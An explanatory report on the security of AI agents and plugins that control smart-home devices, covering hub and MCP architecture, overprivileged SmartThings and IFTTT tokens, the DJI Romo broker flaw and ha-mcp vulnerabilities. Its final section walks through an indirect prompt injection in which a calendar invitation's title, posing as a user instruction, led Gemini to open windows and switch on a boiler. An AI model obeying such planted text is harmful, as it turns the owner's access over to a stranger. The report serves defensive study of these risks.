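# Security of AI agents and plugins connected to Internet-of-Things devices

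## How a language model comes to control a device

The Internet of Things consists of everyday objects with a network connection, such as lamps, locks, thermostats, boilers, cameras and vacuum cleaners. They have sensors, which measure something, or actuators, which switch, heat or move something, and many have both. *P3CRID* (Kulkarni, Mylonas and Vidalis, 2026), which presents a method for finding threats to smart homes, cites a UK government average of nine connected devices per home.

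For years people controlled these devices with an app, a wall switch or a voice assistant that recognised a fixed set of phrases. Now they can also use a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to continue and respond to text. If someone complains that the hall is too bright, the model works out which lamp to adjust and sends the command. Most of the security problems in this subject arise because the model reads a lot of text to do this, and the household writes only some of it.

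### From the bulb upwards

The lowest layer is the device, which makes a physical change on command, such as sliding a bolt or lighting a burner. Engineers call this change actuation. The next layer is usually a hub, a box or program in the home that handles the radio and network protocols of many brands and keeps a list of devices and their current states. One example is Home Assistant, an open-source program that people run on a small computer at home. Some devices also stay connected to their maker's cloud interface, a server on the internet that accepts commands for them. Some homes also run an MQTT broker, a server that uses the MQTT protocol to pass messages between devices and programs by topic. For example, a program can publish "off" under the hall light's topic, and the broker sends the message to every device or program subscribed to that topic.

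The integration layer is the software between a model and a device. Its smallest unit is the tool, a function the model may call, with a name, a text description and a list of parameters. A connector is a program that holds credentials for a device platform and turns tool calls into device commands. The credential is typically an access token, a string that proves a program's right to call an interface, usually on a user's behalf. Usually, anyone who copies the token has the same right until it expires or the owner revokes it. A plugin is third-party software that adds tools or instructions to an assistant; some platforms call it a skill. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which a server offers tools to a model application. It lets a hub's developers write one server that Claude, ChatGPT and others can connect to.

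The assistant, the product a person talks to, is at the top. It counts as an agent when the language model inside it chooses and carries out a series of tool calls towards a goal. Switching off one lamp takes one call, but "Get the house ready for the night" may take a dozen, all chosen by the model.

A command passes from the person to the assistant, then through a tool and a connector to the hub or the manufacturer's cloud, which sends it to the device by radio, over a network or through a message broker. A reply comes back the same way.

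### What people can install in 2026

Home Assistant began letting language models control devices in June 2024, when its *AI agents for the smart home* (2024) announced that agents from Google and OpenAI could act on a home. The owner now picks a model provider or runs a model locally, then decides what the model can access. For Anthropic's Claude models, Home Assistant's manual page *Anthropic* lists two sets of tools. "Device control" covers only what the owner has exposed to voice assistants. "Home Assistant" covers everything, and works for administrators but not for voice devices.

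An outside assistant such as ChatGPT can also initiate a connection to the house over MCP. In *2026.10*, Home Assistant's October release notes, Nijhof (2026) advertises this as connecting "your AI in one click". According to Clubic's *Home Assistant ouvre grand les portes de votre maison à ChatGPT*, a new installation of the MCP server by default shares every model interface registered in the hub, including any added later. Clubic also reports that only administrator accounts can connect by default and that the owner's device permissions still apply.

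*2026.11* (Nijhof, 2026) introduced a Marketplace for third-party add-ons that also accepts custom repositories. Custom integrations can register tools for the model, so the Marketplace is a possible channel for plugins in the sense above. The year's last release, *2026.12* (Nijhof, 2026), extended the built-in AI assistant to help set up the home itself.

Google is replacing its older Google Assistant with Gemini for Home, a voice assistant built on its Gemini models. Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features* lists early access in 20 countries and a feature called Ask Home, which controls devices and creates automations through conversation. In September 2026, Google launched a server that lets outside agents control Google Home devices, as Li (2026) reported in *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude control your smart home*. The server is open to US subscribers on the $20-a-month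 plan. Clubic's *Google Home s'ouvre à ChatGPT et Claude* notes that setting it up requires a Google Cloud project, which will put off most households for now. Google blocks agents from unlocking doors through the server. Digital Trends' *Your Google Home can now take orders from Claude* quotes Google's product lead warning of "unexpected or even undesired behavior" depending on the agent. Amazon's counterpart is Alexa+, a version of its Alexa assistant rebuilt on language models.

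Some hubs and home computers run the agent themselves. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT*, name the SwitchBot AI Hub, whose maker advertises local AI capabilities, and OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own machines. Often only the agent program runs locally while the model runs in a data centre, partly because the local hardware is small. Help Net Security's *LLMs at the edge* describes a prototype by the engineer Alakesh Kalita in which a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card, ran the model and controlled a light, a television and a fan. The larger of two models took up to 208 seconds to respond, while the smaller took under 30 seconds but occasionally misunderstood the command. Both models are now old, but Home Assistant still advises people who experiment with local models to expose fewer than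 25 entities (single controls or readings) to the model.

### "Turn off the hall light"

In a default Home Assistant installation, this sentence may never reach a language model. The older phrase-matching assistant handles commands first and passes the model only those it cannot recognize, according to Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025). This matters for security because persuasion does not work on a phrase matcher. Suppose, though, that the owner has routed every request to the model.

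A microphone picks up the wake word and the sentence that follows, and a speech-to-text service converts the speech to text. Home Assistant lets the owner set up this service as a separate component. Anyone within earshot can provide input at this stage, and so can a loudspeaker. Nijhof asks users whether their television has ever turned on the lights because something on it sounded like the wake phrase. The wake word is the basic check, and some products add voice recognition, at least for some requests. In Gemini for Home, the household manager can limit spoken searches of camera history to recognised voices or open them to guests and children, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*.

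The hub now assembles the prompt, the complete text that the model will receive. The prompt contains standing instructions, the available tools, the exposed devices, earlier turns of the conversation and the new sentence. In a February 2025 copy of Home Assistant's MCP server code, a device's entry can include its names, type, areas and a description. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that scripts the household has written also appear, as tools that the model selects by their text descriptions. The owner writes much of the prompt, but any integration can add tools and accompanying prompt text to a request, according to Home Assistant's developer documentation.

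At this point the hub checks only the list of exposed devices, and the check works. In Clubic's *J'ai laissé une IA prendre le contrôle de ma maison connectée*, a tester connected Claude to his home and asked what equipment was available, but got nothing until he exposed three lamps in his office. The list controls which devices appear in the prompt but doesn't limit what their names and descriptions, or a plugin's prompt fragment, may contain.

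The model controls the lamp only by writing a structured call, which names the turn-off tool and gives the arguments "hall light" for the name and "light" for the type. *SMH-Bench* (2026), a test of language models in simulated homes, represents such an action as *a* = [*d*.*s*(**p**)], where *d* is a device, *s* is one of the services that device offers and **p** is the arguments. The action moves the home from state *H*ₜ to *H*ₜ₊₁ = *T*(*H*ₜ, *a*). If the device lacks the service, or an argument has the wrong type or is out of range, the simulator rejects the action and leaves the home unchanged. Home Assistant also validates the arguments against the tool's declared parameters.

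This check covers only the form of a command, so it rejects a request to set the hall light to 400 per cent brightness but accepts any well-formed command, including a wrong one. Home Assistant's source code includes an instruction for the model to use the turn-off tool to unlock a lock. If the owner has exposed the front door lock to the model, the same tool can turn off the hall light or unlock the door, depending on its arguments, and both calls are valid.

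Models also make wrong calls when there is no attacker. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 13 models tested on the 1,100 tasks in *SMH-Bench*, succeeded on 85.2 per cent. Its success rate was 94 per cent on plain single commands, such as switching the hall light, but only 64 per cent on scheduling automations. Newer models have appeared since, so these figures are probably somewhat low for late 2026. A household that issues twenty commands a day would notice even a much smaller error rate.

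Next the connector attaches its token. When the model works inside the hub, the hub acts as its own connector and uses a separate key to reach and pay the model provider. When an outside assistant calls in over MCP, it must present a token to the hub. Home Assistant requires an administrator's token at the address of each individual model interface, except the basic Assist interface, which offers no administrative functions. If the lamp can be controlled only through its maker's cloud, the hub then presents another token, which the owner granted when linking the two accounts. Anyone who holds a valid token can send requests at this hop. The receiving side checks that the token is genuine and covers the request, but the token doesn't identify the sentence that triggered the call, so a request from the television arrives with the same token as one from the owner.

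The hub sends the command. The time this takes matters to anyone who wants to stop a command on its way. Zhan and colleagues measured it in a set-up they use daily for home automation, where agents on a Mac mini, a phone and a small PC shared one MQTT broker, and Home Assistant connected the broker to the lamps. Over 150 runs, the process took 116.7 milliseconds on average: 36.4 to publish the message, 28.6 to read the lamp's present state, 27.6 to switch it and 24.1 to confirm the new state. Ninety-five per cent of runs finished within about 152 milliseconds. Any program with a login to the broker can send messages at this step, and the broker in that home accepted messages with a forged sender or no sender.

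Finally the lamp reports that it is off, the hub passes the result to the model, and the model composes a sentence for the loudspeaker. The result is new text in the prompt, so the model may also respond to it with another tool call. The sample code in Home Assistant's documentation allows up to ten rounds. A lamp returns little text, but a camera summary, a calendar tool or a web search can return whole paragraphs written by strangers. The documented requirement for a result concerns its format, which must be compatible with JSON, a standard notation for structured data.

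### Data and commands in the same text

Security engineers call each of these hand-overs a trust boundary, a point where data or commands pass between parties that should not trust each other without a check. A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider can feed it input or draw data from it. Smart homes had a large attack surface before language models arrived. Kulkarni and colleagues list the devices, cloud services, mobile and web applications, integrations, communication lines, protocols and home routers, as well as the MQTT servers and web servers that come with home automation.

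A language model changes how software separates data from commands. An ordinary calendar program stores an appointment's title and displays it. If the title is "open the shutters", the shutters stay shut because no part of the program treats a title as a command. Programmers have accidentally broken this separation many times. In SQL injection, the classic attack on databases, text from a web form runs as part of a query. The well-understood remedy is for the program to send the query and the form text to the database separately.

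Nobody has found an equally clean remedy for language models. Instructions, device names, the owner's request and the appointment's title all reach the model as one sequence of text. Developers mark who wrote each part and train models to give the parts different weight, which makes a model less likely to obey a stranger's sentence but doesn't prevent it entirely. Wibowo and Polyzos (2026) conclude in *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* that prompt-level security is insufficient and that something outside the model has to validate what it does.

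In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model reads while working for someone else. Tool poisoning hides the instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads as trusted text. If either attack succeeds, the assistant becomes a confused deputy, a program that an attacker tricks into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The damage it can then do depends on overprivilege, meaning that it holds permissions the task does not need.

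The number of paths from outside text to device actions grows quickly as an assistant gains sources and tools. For example, an assistant might read four sources that outsiders can write to (calendar invitations, e-mail, web pages and a group chat) and have six device tools, for the lights, boiler, shutters, front-door lock, cameras and vacuum cleaner. Text from any of the sources can be in the prompt when the model calls any of the tools, so there are up to 4 × 6 = 24 paths from a source to an action. Without the assistant, the calendar would have no path to the boiler unless someone programmed one, and that person would presumably have thought about what it should do.

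The household is invented, but its features exist in ordinary products. Gemini for Home has settings for calendar, communication and home control side by side, and researchers have used a calendar invitation to make Gemini operate devices. Home Assistant's Claude integration can search the web and fetch pages if the owner enables those functions. Its manual also includes a sample automation that sends the text of incoming Telegram messages directly to the agent. These messages bypass the owner's fixed trigger sentences, which Home Assistant would otherwise check first.

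An assistant with *m* sources and *n* tools has *m* × *n* paths from a source to a tool. Four sources and six tools give 24 paths. Adding a fifth source would create six more, and adding a seventh tool instead would create four more. A source and a tool form a path only if they share a prompt. If the original sources and tools were split evenly between two assistants, there would be 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 paths, provided neither assistant could pass text to the other.

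The number counts paths and does not measure risk. One path may ask the owner for confirmation while another runs unattended, and some sources are far easier for a stranger to reach. The consequences also differ, since a vacuum cleaner that starts at midnight is a nuisance but an unlocked door may lead to a burglary. The count also leaves out sequences of calls, such as a camera check to see whether anyone is home followed by a command to the lock, and anything the assistant stores and acts on later. Wibowo and Polyzos write that each component that extends what an agent can do also extends its attack surface, and they would treat every memory store as a separate trust boundary.

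### Why it matters that the output is physical

Many of an office assistant's mistakes can be undone, at least in principle, by deleting a bad draft or restoring a file, but locking a door again does not undo a stranger's entry. Zhan and colleagues assume that an electric door lock takes about half a second to move, and they argue that a forged unlock command would act faster than a person could intervene. They timed lamps but could not time a lock, because their test home had none. Liebl, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling*, argue more broadly that methods from office computing transfer poorly to such devices. The usual data-flow diagrams have no symbols for sensors, which can expose private life, or actuators, which can injure people.

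Several people in a home also often share one account. Once a home has switched to Google's new assistant, Google makes it available to everyone there, extends it to compatible devices added later, and offers no way to return to the old one. One person can therefore make this decision in an app for everyone else, including lodgers and visitors. In Home Assistant, a tool call carries the identity of the device on which the conversation began. If that device is a smart speaker in a shared kitchen, its identity shows where the request was made but not who made it.

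A boiler or a door lock may stay in place for fifteen years, while the model that controls it may be gone in one or two. Home Assistant already warns owners when a provider has retired the model they chose. The replacement is given the same tools and devices, though nobody has tested it in that house. The devices change much less. Kulkarni and colleagues point out that patching is up to the owner, who may ignore the notice or balk at the price of newer hardware. They also note that everything in a typical home shares one local network, so an intruder in one device can reach the others with little resistance.

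Connected devices are small, single-purpose computers whose limited memory and processing power restrict the defences they can run. Many are mounted on outside walls, where, as Liebl and colleagues note, an attacker can reach the circuit board and the credentials stored on it. Few homes keep logs that would show an intrusion. The lack of logs also affects provenance, the record of which party issued a command, when and why. If the heating has run all night, the owner may want to know whether a guest asked for it, the model misinterpreted a request, or a sentence in an invitation triggered it, but the boiler's history will show only that it received a valid command to switch on.

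## Excess permissions and faulty access checks

A command recorded as valid in a boiler's history has only passed the checks of the server that received it. The server may have skipped a check, and even a thorough check only enforces permissions that someone set up beforehand, which are often wider than the task requires. Both problems can occur without a language model, and researchers were measuring excess permissions in smart homes years before anyone connected a model to a door lock.

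A program's permissions in a home can be written as a set of pairs, each with a device and an operation, such as (front door, lock) or (hall camera, read picture). Let *N* be the pairs a task needs and *G* the pairs the program's credentials allow. The program is overprivileged if *G* contains any pair outside *N*, and the excess is the difference *G* \ *N*.

An excess can arise because the platform's permissions are too coarse. If a platform grants locking and unlocking only together, an app that locks the door at night has to take both. A token may also cover more than its holder needs, perhaps because the developer asked for wide access to save trouble later, or the owner handed over an administrator's token. Finally, a server may confirm that a token is genuine but never check whether it covers the device in the request. The holder can then reach every device connected to the server,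 even if *G* equals *N*. Each problem has to be fixed by different people. Platform designers have to fix coarse permissions, whoever requests or issues a token has to narrow it, and only the server's operator can add a missing check.

### Battery monitors that could open the door

Ten years ago, Samsung's smart-home platform, SmartThings, ran small third-party programs called SmartApps in Samsung's cloud, and these sent commands to the hub in the user's home. Apps asked for "capabilities", which were bundles of commands and readings. The lock capability contained the commands to lock and unlock a door and the reading that shows whether it is locked. In 2016, *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, by Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, compared the commands and readings the apps received with those they used.

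The platform was closed, so the researchers worked from source code. In July 2015 they downloaded 499 of the store's 521 apps and 132 device handlers, the programs that represented physical devices in the cloud. Samsung's documentation listed only 66 of the 93 commands that the platform's 64 capabilities allowed, so the researchers found the rest by generating 64 dummy handlers, each with a single capability, and querying the platform's compiler about them. They then used an analysis program to identify the commands and readings that each app requested but did not use.

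At least 276 apps, or 55 per cent, requested capabilities that included commands or readings they never used. One app that locked doors automatically needed only the lock command, but the capability it requested also let it unlock them. Fernandes and colleagues point out that the commands in a single capability can carry very different risks. Misusing the lock command could shut the family out, while misusing the unlock command could let a burglar in. Similarly, turning an oven off is fairly safe, but turning it on may not be.

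The researchers also found that 213 apps, or 43 per cent, received whole capabilities that they had neither requested nor used. This happened because the user picked a device from a list of those that matched a requested capability, and the platform then gave the app every capability of that device. The standard handler for a door lock had seven capabilities, including battery level, locking and managing PIN codes, so a battery monitor could open the door. The two groups of apps may overlap, so the percentages cannot be added.

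To show that this mattered, the researchers wrote a battery monitor that requested only the battery capability and tested it with a Schlage lock. When the user set a new PIN, the lock's handler sent it in plain text to every app with any access to the lock, and the monitor texted it to the attacker. Of 22 SmartThings users the researchers surveyed, more than 70 per cent said they would be interested in a battery monitor and would give it access to a door lock, but only 14 per cent, about three people, recognised that it could steal the PIN. The sample is tiny, but it's hard to see how anyone could have guessed the risk, since the screen didn't mention PINs.

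The figures of 55 and 43 per cent are probably underestimates for the apps in the sample. Where an app could work with many different device handlers, the researchers assumed the ones with the fewest capabilities, and they counted an app as not overprivileged if the analysis was inconclusive. But they counted apps in a store rather than installations in homes, so an abandoned app had the same weight as a popular one.

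The researchers also found 68 apps, or 13.6 per cent, that already used capabilities they had never requested. These apps seem to have had no malicious purpose. One slowly brightened the bedroom lights in the morning and also changed their colour if the lamps supported it. Another played music when a door opened and also switched the speaker on. If its developer had requested the switch capability, the user would have had to pick the same speaker on two identical screens. The researchers worried that apps like these would make the excess access permanent, because Samsung could not remove it without breaking them.

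### What SmartThings has changed

That platform no longer exists. Samsung announced in *The New Era of Edge and Matter* (2022) that it would start removing the old SmartApps, which were written in the programming language Groovy, on 30 September 2022. SmartThings later set the final shutdown of Groovy integrations for 31 December. The 2016 percentages therefore don't show how many SmartThings apps are overprivileged today.

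Outside programs now connect to SmartThings through OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. The program requests access in the form of "scopes". According to SmartThings' *API Access App Setup*, each scope specifies a type of access (read, write or execute), a type of resource such as devices or locations, and a filter that selects either one resource or all of them. Scopes address one of the worst problems found in 2016, because a battery monitor can now request read access alone, which doesn't let it send commands.

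The automatic locking app would still be overprivileged, because its command needs execute access to the door lock and none of the scopes SmartThings lists separates locking from unlocking. The filter can limit access to one device but not to one command. The guide's example app, which reads and controls devices, also requests access to all of them. Home Assistant also combines operations, though in a tool rather than a permission, since its turn-off tool can also unlock doors. Finer separation is possible, since Google's new server for outside agents blocks them from unlocking doors.

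SmartThings has also shortened the life of its personal access tokens, which users generate for themselves, typically for hobby projects. According to SmartThings' *Authorization and Permissions*, new tokens last 24 hours, whereas those created before 30 December 2024 could last up to 50 years. SmartThings' *Changes To Personal Access Tokens (PAT)* explains that people had used these tokens for permanent integrations, which the company never intended, and describes them as easy to generate, very wide in scope and "basically anonymous".

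Shortening a token's life doesn't change *G*. It only reduces the time a thief has to use a stolen token, and it helps less when an agent runs all year. SmartThings OAuth access tokens also last 24 hours, but each comes with a refresh token that lasts 30 days and can be used to obtain new access tokens. A connector that works unattended has to store both, so an intruder who takes over the connector gets more than a day's access.

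### One token for a whole service

IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", is a cloud service that runs rules such as "if the smoke alarm goes off, turn off the oven". To run this rule, it holds tokens for the user's accounts with the makers of the alarm and the oven. An assistant with connectors to several device makers holds similar tokens, so the research on IFTTT's tokens remains useful.

Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2017), in *Decoupled-IFTTT*, used test accounts to authorise 128 of the 297 services that IFTTT supported in April 2016. For 122 of them, the user had to accept everything that IFTTT requested or refuse it all. Only four, including SmartThings, let the user choose which data or devices to share. In 107 cases, the token's scope was empty or a generic word such as "ifttt", which did not show what the token could do.

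They then tested what the tokens could do. The researchers couldn't see IFTTT's own tokens, which passed directly between servers, so they obtained tokens with the same scope for their own test accounts. They called each function of a service twice, once with the working token and once with a corrupted copy. Most calls failed either way because the other inputs were random, but when the two tokens produced different errors, the researchers could usually tell whether the working one had passed the permission check.

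This took a lot of manual work, and only 69 services could be tested this way. The researchers tested 24 of them, with 941 functions in total, and found that 18 had given IFTTT access to functions that none of its rules could use. The widely quoted figure of 75 per cent describes these 24 services, not all 297. The sample wasn't random, because it combined eight popular services with all 16 device services that the method could handle. Ten of the 16 device services were overprivileged, as were all eight of the others. On average, an overprivileged service gave IFTTT access to 26 functions that it didn't need.

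*Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues, 2018), the peer-reviewed version of this work, describes three cases in detail. IFTTT offered users no way to delete files on Google Drive, because deletion was too risky, but its token could delete them. IFTTT's token for Particle, which makes small programmable circuit boards, could replace the software on a board. IFTTT's rules for the MyFox home security system could only arm and disarm the alarm, but the token could also stop the cameras recording and switch heaters and sockets. MyFox had no scopes, so IFTTT had to request complete access or do without the service.

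It is therefore often unclear whom to blame. The device maker may have offered nothing narrower, or IFTTT may have asked for too much, and either company may have written the software that connects them. Fernandes and colleagues find a reason for the excess that doesn't involve carelessness. A user authorises a service once and can then create any number of rules with it. If every rule had its own narrow token, the user would have to log in and approve a request for each one. (The researchers also built a prototype that issues narrow tokens without the extra prompts.)

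Both papers examine what an intruder could do with IFTTT's tokens, and neither reports that anyone had stolen them. Both also describe the services as they were in 2016, and at least SmartThings has changed its scopes since. IFTTT was still receiving excess data years later. *Practical Data Access Minimization in Trigger-Action Platforms* (Chen, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter on real users' rules, and it removed a median of four pieces of sensitive data per rule.

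A language model makes some of this excess easier to reach. IFTTT ran fixed rules, so functions that no rule used stayed idle unless someone stole the token, whereas a model chooses its calls at run time. Let *T* be the set of operations that the connector offers the model as tools. An attacker who manipulates the model through its prompt can reach only the operations in both *T* and *G*, while one who steals the token can reach all of *G*. Removing a dangerous tool therefore protects against a manipulated model but not against a stolen token. IFTTT's Google Drive users were exposed to token theft in this way, because the token allowed deletion even though their menu had no delete function.

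### Two ways into Home Assistant

People who build an agent for Home Assistant have to decide how much of the hub it can reach. The Assist interface reaches only the devices the owner has exposed. The REST interface, a general web interface for programs, also covers integrations and automations.

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, chose the REST interface because they wanted agents that could repair a smart home as well as operate it. They rejected Assist because its scope was "very limited" and excluded all administrative tasks. Their test cases included integrations that had gone offline, automations that had stopped halfway, sensors that disagreed and updates that had to be rolled back.

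Suppose the heating doesn't come on at six in the morning. An agent using Assist can see that the thermostat is off and turn it on, but that solves the problem only until the next morning. An agent with wider access might find that the heating automation failed because it depends on a weather service that went offline overnight. It could then restore the service or change the automation so that it works the next day. But an agent that can change the heating automation can probably also change the one that locks the front door.

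A repair agent also needs wide access because nobody knows in advance what will break. To be able to repair every fault, it needs all the operations that any of the faults requires. Suppose there are ten kinds of fault and each requires three operations that no other fault does. The agent then needs 30 operations, 27 of which are excess during any single repair. The owner could instead approve each operation when the agent requests it, but people want such an agent partly to avoid dealing with the hub themselves.

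Convenience led to excess permissions in both the SmartThings music app and IFTTT's single login. Wider access saved users a screen, a login or a question every day, while the danger remained hypothetical until something went wrong. Product designers also feel pressure to make things convenient, which may be why Home Assistant's Claude integration has an unrestricted tool set for administrators alongside the limited one.

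Usefulness doesn't justify all the excess permissions, however. Much of a repair is reading logs, states and settings, so an agent could have wide permission to read and narrow permission to change things, as the current SmartThings scopes allow. Wide read access still carries a risk, because a home's sensors show when nobody is in, but it doesn't let the agent open a door. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez don't discuss this option. They also gave up the protection of Assist for tasks on which none of their agents scored above 50 per cent.

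They did take precautions. They gave the agent a temporary token that an authorised user could revoke from the Home Assistant dashboard before it expired. They wrote each of the agent's tools by hand and included none for the layer that manages the hub's operating system and network. The test home contained both real devices, such as a smart light, and dummy ones, but no critical devices.

The hand-written tools are probably the strongest of these limits on the agent itself, because they apply regardless of what the model writes. When Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez told the agent to fetch information from the restricted layer, it tried with the tools it had and failed. The attempt was harmless because each tool was narrow. A single general-purpose tool, such as one that sends any request to the hub, might have let the agent succeed. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez present the restricted tools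 as a way to reduce harm from mistakes and prompt injection, but they describe only attempts that they requested directly, and an attacker's hidden instructions might be more persistent or better aimed.

The token offers weaker protection. It is designed to simulate a privileged user's access, so a thief who copied it could contact the hub directly and bypass the hand-written tools. The owner can revoke it quickly, but only after noticing a problem. By then the thief could already have opened an electric lock, so revocation would mainly prevent later intrusions.

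The simplest precaution is to give the agent no access to critical devices. This works whether an attacker manipulates the model or steals its token, provided the hub can't control those devices either. In the hypothetical household with 24 paths from outside text to a device, removing the lock tool would close the four that lead to the lock. But many people buy a smart lock so that they can control it from the hub.

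### Seven thousand vacuum cleaners

In February 2026 the press reported a case in which an owner's precautions would have made no difference. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to help him work out how the robot communicated with DJI's servers. He then extracted the security token that, according to Fortune (2026), was meant to prove that he owned that robot. When his program connected, nearly 7,000 vacuum cleaners in 24 countries responded.

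Popular Science reports that his credentials gave access to the other robots' live cameras, microphones, maps and status data. He hadn't stolen a password, and his token was genuine, but the servers accepted it as proof that he owned everyone's robot.

Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* explains that the robots communicated through an MQTT broker that had no access controls for individual topics. A broker should check that a login is genuine and then which topics that login may read and write. DJI's broker did only the first check, so anyone with a token for one robot could read the messages of the others. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs*, a notice on the website of Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, also attributes the problem to a misconfiguration on DJI's side.

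Azdoufal's nominal set *G* was about right, since an owner should be able to control his own robot, but the broker never checked it. Narrower scopes, shorter token lives and a careful choice of tools would not have protected the other owners, because the weakness was in how the server handled someone else's token.

Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge, a technology news site, which contacted DJI. The company told Popular Science that it had found the vulnerability itself in an internal review in late January and had started work on it immediately. It released a first patch on 8 February and completed a second on 10 February. Both installed automatically.

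DroneXL (2026) accepts that DJI may well have started fixing the flaw before Azdoufal went public, but disputes that it was fixed when the company said it was. A DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the flaw was fixed. Shortly afterwards, Azdoufal demonstrated that thousands of robots, including the journalist's review unit, were still reporting to him. The first patch hadn't reached all of DJI's servers. During the demonstration, Azdoufal used the serial number of the journalist's robot to find it from another country. According to Malwarebytes, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80 per cent of its battery left, and he produced an accurate map of the home.

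By then DJI had blocked the most alarming functions. Azdoufal could no longer drive the journalist's robot, see through its camera or listen through its microphone, according to The Verge's report, reprinted by Digitpatrox. By the next morning he had lost access to every robot, including his own. The journalist therefore saw direct evidence that one owner could obtain other people's maps and status data. The claim about cameras and microphones relies more on Azdoufal's account, though The Verge reports that DJI restricted that access after he and the journalist raised the problem.

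TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that DJI's February patches hadn't fixed everything, and DroneXL mentions at least two further vulnerabilities. One let an owner view his own robot's camera without entering the PIN. This is a much smaller problem than access to strangers' homes, except perhaps for people who live with the owner.

AI had a limited role in the incident. Nobody attacked a home agent, and no model controlled the vacuums. The coding assistant, which Malwarebytes identifies as Claude Code, helped Azdoufal understand the protocol, but the access check was already missing. Popular Science warns that such assistants make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to exploit flaws. That is plausible, but Azdoufal is a software engineer, so his case is weak evidence of what a beginner could do. It does suggest that makers can no longer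 rely on obscure protocols to keep hobbyists out.

The case matters for home agents because many of them depend on device makers' servers like DJI's. If an owner had connected an agent through DJI's cloud, the agent's token would presumably have given access to the same 7,000 robots. The agent's tools might have been limited to the owner's robot, but a thief could have used the token without them.

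### Two flaws in a Home Assistant connector

A connector's own access checks can be faulty. Two vulnerabilities in ha-mcp, an unofficial program that lets model applications control Home Assistant over MCP, became public on 11 March 2026. Both concerned an optional beta sign-in mode that uses OAuth, in which the person connecting an application approves its access on a consent page.

NVD's *CVE-2026-32111 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the first. The consent page asked for the address of the Home Assistant installation, and the connector sent a request to that address without checking it. An outsider who could open the page could enter any address without logging in, including those of other machines on the connector's own network, and could tell from the resulting errors what was there. By repeating this, the outsider could roughly map equipment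 that the home router normally hides. Two other parts of the program, which handle tool calls in the same mode, had the same weakness.

The connector was a confused deputy because it let an outsider use its position inside the network to send requests. The flaw had little to do with how much access any token granted, and exposing only a few lamps wouldn't have helped, because the requests didn't have to go to Home Assistant. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32111* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw as medium severity, at 5.3 out of 10. An attacker could use it to map the network and choose which devices to try next, but the map alone wouldn't give access to them.

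The second flaw was in how the program built the consent page. According to *CVE-2026-32112* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, the program copied text from the link into the page without escaping it (marking it as text to display). An attacker could put code in a link, and if the person who ran the connector followed it, their browser would run the code as part of the page. Like SQL injection, this old kind of web vulnerability has a reliable fix, which here is to escape the text.

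OSV lists a severity of 6.8, also medium. The score is raised by the serious consequences, since code running in the operator's browser could read or alter sensitive information. It is lowered by the difficulty of the attack, since the attacker had to be able to reach the sign-in address and then persuade the operator to follow the link. Neither entry records an attack on a real home.

Version 7.0.0 of ha-mcp fixes both flaws. They probably affected few people, since an owner has to configure the beta mode deliberately. The standard setup uses a private web address and a Home Assistant token stored in advance. This avoids the faulty page, but anyone who learns the address can presumably use the connector with the stored token. A sign-in page is in principle better, because each application has to obtain the owner's approval. However, strangers may be able to open that page, and both ha-mcp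 flaws were in the process that starts there.

DJI could patch its servers for every owner at once, but people who run ha-mcp at home have to find out about the new version and install it themselves.

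## Text, sound and images mistaken for the user's commands

Indirect prompt injection can succeed even when every check works as designed, unlike the failures of DJI's broker and ha-mcp's sign-in page, where a check was missing or faulty. A well-patched server and a token with narrow permissions don't protect a home whose assistant takes instructions from the wrong person.

Suppose a stranger wants to open a window in someone's flat. The device platform would refuse his command because he has no valid token, but the owner's assistant has one. So the stranger puts a sentence somewhere the assistant will read it, such as in an e-mail. If the model acts on the sentence, the connector attaches the owner's token and the platform opens the window. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, because the stranger has used the owner's authority without ever holding the token.

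A safe check would need to consider both what the assistant's credentials allow and what the author of an instruction is entitled to request. The owner is entitled to have the window opened, but the stranger isn't entitled to request anything. The platform can check a command only against the assistant's credentials, because neither the command nor its token shows whose instruction led to it. The model is slightly better placed because it has the whole prompt, but it has to infer the author from text that the stranger partly wrote.

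A language model can become a confused deputy because it follows instructions in ordinary language, which is also why people want it in their homes. The problem in ha-mcp, by contrast, was a coding mistake.

### An invitation that opened the windows

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used calendar invitations to make Google's Gemini open windows, switch on a boiler and control the lights in a flat. They presented the work at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 (Engadget, *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home*). They attacked only their own accounts and surroundings. They name the models as Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro, which were in use in early 2025 and which Google has since replaced several times.

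The attacker needs the victim's e-mail address and sends an invitation with instructions for Gemini in its title. Google Calendar can add invitations from everyone, only from senders the user knows, or only once the user has responded by e-mail. Nassi and colleagues assume that most people never change this setting. They also point out that allowing only known senders doesn't help against a spouse, a boss or a former friend, and that Google warns users this option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts.

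The invitation has no effect until the victim asks Gemini a routine question, such as what events are coming up. Gemini then fetches the list of events, which brings the attacker's title into the conversation. The attacker has worded the title to look like the end of the list followed by an instruction from the user. The instruction is to wait for a polite word such as "thanks" and then use the Google Home tool. When the victim thanks Gemini for reading out the events, Gemini uses the tool to open the window.

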